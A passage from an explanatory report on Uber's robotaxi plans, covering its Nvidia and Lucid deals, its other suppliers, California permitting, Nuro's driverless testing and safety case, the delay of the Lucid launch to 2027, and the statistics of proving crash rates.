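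The third part of the plan is data. According to Uber's announcement, the companies agreed in January 2025 to work on it together, using Nvidia's Cosmos models, which generate realistic driving scenes, and its cloud computing service, DGX Cloud. In October 2025 they added what they call a data factory, for which Uber will collect more than 3 million hours of driving data. Nvidia will provide the processors and the tools for sorting the data and running simulations.

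Most hours of driving are uneventful, so the first job is to find the rare moments that are useful for training, such as a child on a scooter coming out between two parked vans. Nvidia's tools can rebuild the recorded scene as a simulation, then change it to dusk, add rain or make the scooter faster. Developers can train their software on some versions and test it on others.

Collecting 3 million hours is a large but feasible task. In 2026 Uber set up a team called AV Labs, which is deploying hundreds of cars with sensors to gather data for its self-driving partners, according to Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026). If each car recorded for 12 hours a day, 500 cars would need about 16 months. Uber has not said whether the AV Labs cars will supply the 3 million hours, and it insists it is not trying to build its own driving system again.

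### New cities and carmakers in 2026

In March 2026 Nvidia and Uber announced a more specific plan to launch a fleet in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in the first half of 2027 and expand to 28 cities on four continents by 2028. Nvidia's own DRIVE AV software would drive every car in the fleet. Khosrowshahi repeated both dates in August, in Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

This time the companies announced cities and dates but no number of vehicles. They could meet the 28-city goal with 280 cars, ten in each city, so meeting it would be weak evidence that they could reach 100,000.

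They also did not say which cars would be on the road in early 2027. Stellantis could not supply them if it starts production in 2028. The most likely candidate is the new Mercedes-Benz S-Class, because Nvidia lists it as a robotaxi project with Uber that uses DRIVE AV.

On the same day in March, Nvidia announced that BYD, Geely, Isuzu and Nissan were building vehicles on Hyperion. This did not mean that all four would supply Uber; Isuzu, for instance, is working on self-driving buses. Nissan has since joined a robotaxi programme with Wayve and Uber, and Stellantis is working with the same two companies. Nvidia does not make clear whether Stellantis's work with Wayve involves the 5,000 cars announced in October.

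In June, Nvidia added a robotaxi programme in Munich with Uber and the software company Autobrains. The three companies hoped to launch it later in 2026 but had not yet named the carmaker, according to Nvidia (2026).

### How the target differs from the Lucid order

A network-wide target is the number of vehicles a company hopes to have on its service, regardless of who makes or owns them. Unlike Lucid's contract with Uber, it does not oblige anyone to buy vehicles.

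| | Uber–Nvidia target | Lucid order |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Not named | Uber and its fleet operators |
| Seller | Several carmakers, with a number only for Stellantis | Lucid |
| Number | 100,000 | At least 20,000 at first, about 35,000 since April 2026 |
| Timing | Growth starts in 2027, with no end date | Six years from the start of production of each model |
| Conditions | None published | Lucid must meet requirements for volume, quality and timing |
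| Money | No price or total published | Prices redacted; Uber separately bought $500 million of Lucid shares |

The October announcement gives carmakers no grounds to sue Uber if it falls short of 100,000 Nvidia-powered vehicles, though Stellantis may have rights under a contract that is not public. Lucid, by contrast, can take Uber to arbitration if Uber buys too few of its vehicles after Lucid has met its conditions. Nvidia's March 2026 release ends with a routine but apt notice that readers should not treat the company's statements as "a commitment, promise, or legal obligation".

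The target is still useful to both companies, and neither has to pay anything if growth is slow. It gives carmakers a reason to adopt Hyperion, since Uber might then want their cars, and Nvidia makes sales on every car that uses the design. Uber can use the target to show investors that it has alternatives to Waymo.

#### Whether Lucid's cars count towards the 100,000

Uber and Nvidia's target of 100,000 robotaxis includes the 20,000 Lucid vehicles with Nuro's system that Uber had committed to in July, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics, so adding the two figures would count the Lucid vehicles twice.

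The target of 100,000 included the Lucid and Stellantis vehicles, which left 75,000 without a named carmaker in October 2025. Uber and Nvidia expected existing and future partners to supply the rest.

The enlarged Lucid order's place in the plan is less certain. Nvidia describes the current robotaxi's Thor computer as part of the Hyperion platform, so the Midsize Plus would presumably count toward the target too if it used the same computer. But neither company has said that the target now includes 35,000 Lucid vehicles. The Lucid robotaxis are also not part of the 28-city fleet, because Nuro's software drives them.

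In August 2026, Uber published a similar figure of about 120,000, but it counted vehicles that all of Uber's partners had committed to its network "over the coming years", whether or not they used Nvidia's technology. Uber gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how many are firm and how many are options or plans.

### Uber's other suppliers

Lucid and Nuro are two of many partners. In August 2026 Uber had autonomous vehicles in seven cities and expected to reach as many as 15 by the end of the year. Its main arrangements include:

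| Partner | What it contributes | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Cars and driving system | Operating in Austin and Atlanta |
| WeRide | Cars and driving system | Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Riyadh |
| Motional | Cars and driving system | Driverless in Las Vegas by December 2026 |
| Zoox | Cars and driving system | Las Vegas, planned for late 2026 |
| Wayve | Driving system | London and Tokyo, planned for late 2026 |
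| Lucid and Nuro | Cars from Lucid, driving system from Nuro | Bay Area, now planned for early 2027 |
| Nvidia | Driving system and hardware design | Los Angeles and the Bay Area in 2027 |
| Rivian | Cars and driving system | Possibly San Francisco and Miami in 2028 |

S&P Global (2026) lists the three WeRide cities. The Motional entry comes from *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Broderick, 2026), and most of the planned launches come from Khosrowshahi's remarks on the August call.

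Rivian could become a larger supplier than Lucid. Uber plans to take up to 50,000 Rivian vehicles, subject to conditions. That figure is a maximum, while Lucid's contract sets a minimum, so the numbers alone don't show which company will supply more. If both programmes went badly, Uber might take very few Rivian vehicles without breaking its commitment.

Rivian also supplies both the car and the driving system, and Khosrowshahi told investors that its parts would be very affordable. Rivian's car therefore competes directly with the Lucid Midsize Plus, which is due to enter production in late 2028.

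### The $10 billion budget

Uber expects to commit more than $10 billion to autonomous vehicles "over the coming years". That is about as much as its whole business generated in free cash flow in the 12 months to June 2026. The sum covers three kinds of spending:

- shares in partner companies
- infrastructure, such as property and support for fleet operations
- offtake commitments, which are promises to buy a manufacturer's vehicles.

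Uber's finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, said the company had already announced most of these investments, so the $10 billion is not on top of the Lucid and Nuro deals. He said the share purchases in self-driving software companies were tied to milestones and meant to put Uber at the "front of the line" for their systems. He also said that for every dollar Uber invested, its partners had raised another $2.50 from others. Some of those investors would probably have invested without Uber.

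A rough calculation suggests that Uber does not plan to pay for every vehicle itself. Khosrowshahi said Lucid's car costs about $70,000 to $80,000. At $75,000 each, 120,000 vehicles would cost $9 billion. That would leave little more than $1 billion for everything else, and Uber has already spent $500 million on Lucid shares alone. So either most of the other vehicles will be much cheaper, or someone else will own many of them. Uber says it is looking for outside investors to help finance the fleets.

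### Do many suppliers help Uber or weaken its commitment to Lucid?

Waymo is Uber's strongest reason to have many suppliers. Transport Topics reported in August 2026 that Waymo led the American market and had been launching in more cities on its own app instead of Uber's, which had made some investors doubt Uber's future. Asked about Waymo on the August call, Khosrowshahi said he expected the two companies' work in Austin and Atlanta to continue in 2027, but that Uber wanted to be sure it was "not dependent on one partner".

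He compared the industry to AI models, where several strong developers emerged instead of one winner. If the same happens with driving systems, developers will compete for riders, and Uber can bargain over its share of each fare. The comparison suits Uber, but it is weaker for robotaxis because replacing one with another takes new vehicles, new permits and retrained staff, while a software company can switch AI models in an afternoon.

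Running several types of vehicle is also expensive while the fleet is small. If 2,000 vehicles were spread evenly over 15 cities, each city would have about 133. If three suppliers shared a city equally, each would have about 44 cars there, and each type would need its own spare parts and trained mechanics. Uber could reduce that cost by giving each supplier different cities, but then it would have no immediate replacement if one of them failed.

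Hyperion should make it easier for Uber to add suppliers, because several would use similar hardware. But it would also make Uber more dependent on Nvidia. A shortage of Thor computers, or a fault in them, could affect Lucid, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan at once, even though Uber had chosen three carmakers to spread its risk.

For Uber, the benefits probably outweigh these drawbacks. Lucid's finances are weak, and several of the driving systems have not yet been proven in a public service, so relying on any single partner would be reckless. Uber also has time to wait, because autonomous vehicles provided less than 0.5% of its trips, according to Khosrowshahi.

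Lucid has more reason to worry. On the August call, Khosrowshahi called the Lucid programme "highly strategic" and said the order had "kind of guaranteed volume". But Uber plans to offer Nvidia's fleet in the Bay Area within months of the Lucid launch there, and perhaps Rivian's the year after. If those cars are cheaper or more reliable, Uber will want to send riders to them and will have more reason to use any exit the Lucid contract allows.

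Under the published terms, a better offer from Rivian or Nvidia would not release Uber from the Lucid order. But once Uber has other cars, it could cut the order over a late delivery that it might otherwise have forgiven.

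## Testing, permits and the delayed public launch

On 24 November 2026, Uber, Lucid and Nuro postponed the public launch of the Lucid robotaxi from 2026 to the first quarter of 2027. They also announced that Nuro had begun running the cars on public roads near San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. Lucid had not started building the cars for the public service, and Nuro seemed to need two more California permits before anyone could pay for a driverless ride.

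### The four stages and their permits

After testing with a safety operator, a company moves to driverless testing, in which the car must handle its own mistakes and breakdowns. Employee rides, with or without an operator, add passengers who know the car is experimental and whose employer wants it to succeed. A paid public service carries strangers who have no reason to be patient with the car.

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a self-driving car may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers and charge them. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, driverless testing and commercial deployment.

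The California Public Utilities Commission runs four programmes, according to its *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. Two pilot programmes, one with a driver and one without, allow free rides in test cars. Two deployment programmes, again with and without a driver, allow fares, but a company must also obtain a DMV deployment permit.

| Stage | DMV permit | CPUC permit | Nuro's position |
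|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety operator | Testing with a driver | None if the car carries no passengers | Has the permit |
| Driverless testing | Driverless testing | None if the car carries no passengers | Has the permit for the Gravity |
| Employee rides with an operator | Testing with a driver | Drivered pilot | Has both |
| Employee rides without an operator | Driverless testing | Driverless pilot, if the rides count as passenger service | Has the DMV permit; its May 2026 CPUC permit does not cover these rides |
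| Paid driverless service | Deployment | Driverless deployment | Has a DMV permit for low speeds only; had not applied for the CPUC permit by May 2026 |

It is unclear whether employee rides always need the CPUC's permission. Uber employees began riding in the Gravity in April 2026, but Nuro did not receive its drivered pilot permit until 7 May. The companies may have regarded these employees as part of the test rather than as passengers. If the driverless rides need a permit, Nuro must give the CPUC a passenger safety plan and keep a communication link open between passengers and remote staff throughout each ride.

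### What Nuro may do in California

Nuro holds the California DMV permits, and Uber does not appear on any of the lists the DMV updated in October and November 2026. Nuro may test the Gravity without an operator in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties at any hour, in light rain and light to moderate fog, at up to 45 mph. Those limits exclude San Francisco and driving on freeways at normal speed. With an operator aboard, Nuro may test on any public road in the state.

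Nuro also has a DMV deployment permit for the same two counties, but it covers speeds of only 25 to 35 mph and dates from Nuro's years as a delivery company (Robotics & Automation News, 2021). The same entry appears in the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* of March 2025, four months before the Gravity deal. In May 2026, Electrek reported that paid Gravity rides would need both a DMV deployment permit and a CPUC driverless permit, and that Nuro had not yet applied for either. The DMV's deployment entry for Nuro was still unchanged on 5 November.

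The extra 10 mph makes a considerable difference to safety. A car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 28 metres to stop from 35 mph and about 44 metres from 45 mph. Evidence that a small delivery pod is safe at 35 mph is therefore of limited use in judging whether a large SUV is safe at 45 mph.

Nuro applied to the California Public Utilities Commission for a permit on 9 April 2026. The commission's *Class P Charter-Party Permit* (2026) allows Nuro to carry passengers only with a qualified test operator in the car and prohibits it from accepting any payment. Nuro also needs an airport's permission to serve that airport. The permit runs until May 2029.

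The DMV tightened its rules on 28 April 2026. Companies must now test a light vehicle for 50,000 miles at each phase and prepare a structured safety case covering hardware, software and operations, according to Automotive Fleet. Inside Global Tech, a legal publication, says this means a company needs at least 100,000 miles of testing before it can deploy a driverless car. Changes to an existing permit can also trigger new mileage and safety-case requirements, so Nuro probably cannot add the Gravity to its old deployment permit without meeting them.

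The mileage should not be much of an obstacle, since ten cars each driving 240 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in three weeks. Assembling a convincing safety case is likely to take longer.

### How Nuro builds its safety case

A safety case breaks the broad claim that the robotaxi is safe enough for a given service into narrower claims that engineers can test. Nuro draws its evidence from simulation, closed-course tests and supervised driving on public roads.

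The safety case might include, for example, the claim that the robotaxi always gives way to pedestrians when turning right across a crossing, a situation GeekRadar identified in Lucid's pictures of the passenger screen. The three methods could test that claim.

In simulation, engineers can vary a pedestrian's speed, a pedestrian's starting position and the lighting. Ten values for each give them 1,000 versions of the same turn to test without endangering anyone. But the results depend on how realistic the simulated people, sensors and brakes are.

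The real car then makes the turn on a closed course, where engineers can measure how soon it detects a dummy and how far it travels before it stops. They can also stage situations that would be too dangerous to stage on a street. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nuro's driverless tests at its Las Vegas course covered encounters with pedestrians and with road users who failed to yield the right of way.

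Supervised driving on public roads exposes the car to behaviour nobody planned. For example, a pedestrian might step off the kerb, stop to read a message and then wave the car through. If the car misjudges this, the safety operator takes over, and engineers can add the situation to their simulations.

The testing methods can still all miss a situation if nobody thinks of it and it does not come up on the road. In the fatal 2018 crash, Uber's system never classified Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle, as a pedestrian. Simulating a thousand pedestrians at marked crossings would not necessarily have exposed that fault.

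A company testing driverless cars also has to plan for breakdowns and police stops. When Nuro received an earlier driverless testing permit in 2020, California required it to monitor its vehicles continuously, train its remote operators and give emergency crews instructions for handling the vehicles, according to Law Street Media's *Nuro Allowed To Test Driverless Vehicles In California*. The DMV has since revised its rules, but a company still has to address all of these issues before it can remove the operator from the car.

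### From supervised tests to an empty driver's seat

After the first autonomous road tests in December 2025, Nuro tested the Gravity around the clock in the Bay Area and Houston, with an operator in every car. In April 2026, selected Uber employees began requesting rides through the Uber app, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi*. An operator still sat behind the wheel. Testing with passengers can reveal problems that don't arise without them, such as riders leaving a door ajar or being unable to find the pick-up point.

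Press reports usually date Nuro's driverless testing permit for the Gravity to May, but Nuro says it received the permit in April. The companies then expected to start driverless tests later in the year, according to Engadget's *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads*. They announced the start about seven months after Nuro got the permit. Operators stayed in the cars over the summer even though the DMV had already approved driverless tests, presumably because Nuro needed the time to build its safety case.

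The first driverless tests are in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, south of San Francisco. The companies plan to expand the tests to other parts of the Bay Area in 2027, Maxwell reported. By March 2025, Nuro had permission to test its delivery robots in all four cities with nobody aboard. Nuro's familiarity with its home area makes it a sensible place to begin, but also makes success there weaker evidence that the system can cope with a city that is new to Nuro.

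The companies have chosen Houston as their second market and aim to start service there in mid-2027, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Uber, Nuro, Lucid plan Houston robo-taxi rollout by 2027*. The cars there still have safety operators, GeekRadar noted.

Texas has traditionally regulated self-driving cars more lightly than California, as InsideEVs' *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For* also notes. For years, Texas required no special state permit to run them. Under a law passed in 2025, companies need authorization from the Texas DMV before operating driverless vehicles commercially, so the partners will need state approval in Houston too.

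### Missing test results

In May, Nuro put the test fleet at nearly 100 Gravitys, although Electrek reported that month that Lucid had delivered only 75. By November the fleet had passed 100, according to Kothari in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*.

Kothari included the whole fleet in the driverless tests, but fewer cars are probably running empty, because some are in Houston with operators aboard. The cars in the new tests also have upgraded hardware and software, so Nuro has to show that its earlier results still apply to them.

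Press coverage of the November announcement leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the tests:

- how many cars run without an operator, and how far they have driven
- how many miles the Gravity drove under supervision
- how often operators took over, and how many of those interventions prevented a crash
- how many crashes the cars have had, and how serious they were.

Nuro drove its more than one million autonomous miles in other vehicles before the Gravity programme began, so that total includes no Gravity testing.

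California's DMV may provide some of the missing information. It publishes collision reports from companies that test in the state. Its annual disengagement reports have described when and where human drivers had to take control, according to Movemnt's *Autonomous vehicles logged 4 million test miles on California roads in 2024*.

Intervention figures are hard to compare between companies. A company that records an intervention every 5,000 miles in a busy city centre may well have a better system than a company that records one every 10,000 miles on quiet suburban roads. A cautious operator who takes over early also makes the software look worse than one who waits.

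### Why the launch moved to 2027

The partners had planned since July 2025 to launch in late 2026, and in June 2026 they still expected to do so, Faisal reported. Maxwell, Kothari and Faisal all gave the new date, but none cited a reason from the companies for the delay.

Lack of time explains much of the delay. On 24 November, the companies had 37 days left to launch by the end of 2026. They would have had to complete the driverless tests, give employees driverless rides, obtain the remaining permits and build cars for the public.

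Lucid expected to start building the first commercial cars in the following weeks, according to AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026), an automated summary of news reports. So production had not begun by 24 November, and the forecast does not confirm that it has begun since. If Lucid starts production in December, it will narrowly meet the late-2026 target, and Uber's six-year period for buying the cars will begin.

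Even then, the companies would have at most four months before the end of March. In that time, Lucid and Nuro must also check the sensors on the first factory-built cars before passengers can ride in them.

The permits could take longer. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, applied for a driverless deployment permit on 5 November 2021, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. The CPUC approved the application almost seven months later, on 2 June 2022, the first approval of its kind. If its review of Nuro took as long, Nuro would have had to apply by early September 2026 to charge fares by the end of March 2027. The CPUC has more experience now and may move faster, but it still has to review each company's plan.

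If the fare permit came late, the companies could still technically meet the new launch date by offering the public free rides. Nuro would first need a permit under the CPUC's driverless pilot programme.

The companies could launch by the end of March, but the schedule is tight. They are more likely to meet it with a few cars in a small part of the Bay Area than with a large fleet.

### What driverless testing can show

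Removing the operator is a meaningful sign of readiness, because Nuro must be confident enough to test with nobody aboard to correct a mistake, and the DMV had to approve the tests. In driverless tests, engineers can also see whether the car gets past a double-parked lorry, waits or asks for help. When an operator takes over in a supervised test, engineers can only estimate what the car would have done.

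The tests reveal much less about rare crashes, because a small fleet does not drive far enough. If crashes happen at random at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). Setting that chance at 5% gives the distance a company must drive without a crash to be 95% confident that its true rate is below *r*:

*n* ≈ 3 ÷ *r*

The 50,000 miles that the DMV requires at this stage are too few to show that the robotaxi drives as well as a person, even if Nuro completes them without a crash. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, so an average driver would have about a 90% chance of covering 50,000 miles without one. After a crash-free 50,000 miles, Nuro could be 95% confident only that the robotaxi crashes less than once every 16,700 miles.

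Deaths are rarer still, at a little over one per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Robotaxis would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with the same confidence that their rate was below one per 100 million. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 240 miles a day, would need 34 years. Waymo's roughly 4,000 vehicles could do it in about ten months at the same daily mileage.

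No company could drive that far before launching, so requiring it would be unreasonable. Nuro can learn from near misses and minor crashes, which are much more common, and can use simulation to study dangerous situations without waiting for them to occur. But both methods depend on assumptions about how well near misses and simulated crashes predict real ones.

Problems that are rare in a small fleet can also become frequent in a large one. If each car needed rescuing once every 10,000 miles, ten cars would need help about once every four days, while 20,000 cars would need it 480 times a day. Nuro also expects Uber to take over remote assistance when the service opens, so a good record under Nuro's own staff would not fully show how well remote assistance will work for the public.

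Because all the cars run the same software, a single fault or storm can affect them all at once. According to AiSeek, even Waymo, with its long lead, paused its service in the area on 23 November because of the weather. California regulators had also recently ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways over safety concerns.

The safest response is to add cars slowly and stop when the results get worse. A fleet of 50 can expose a fault before thousands of cars have it. Expanding slowly would cost Lucid money, because it needs Uber to buy cars quickly.
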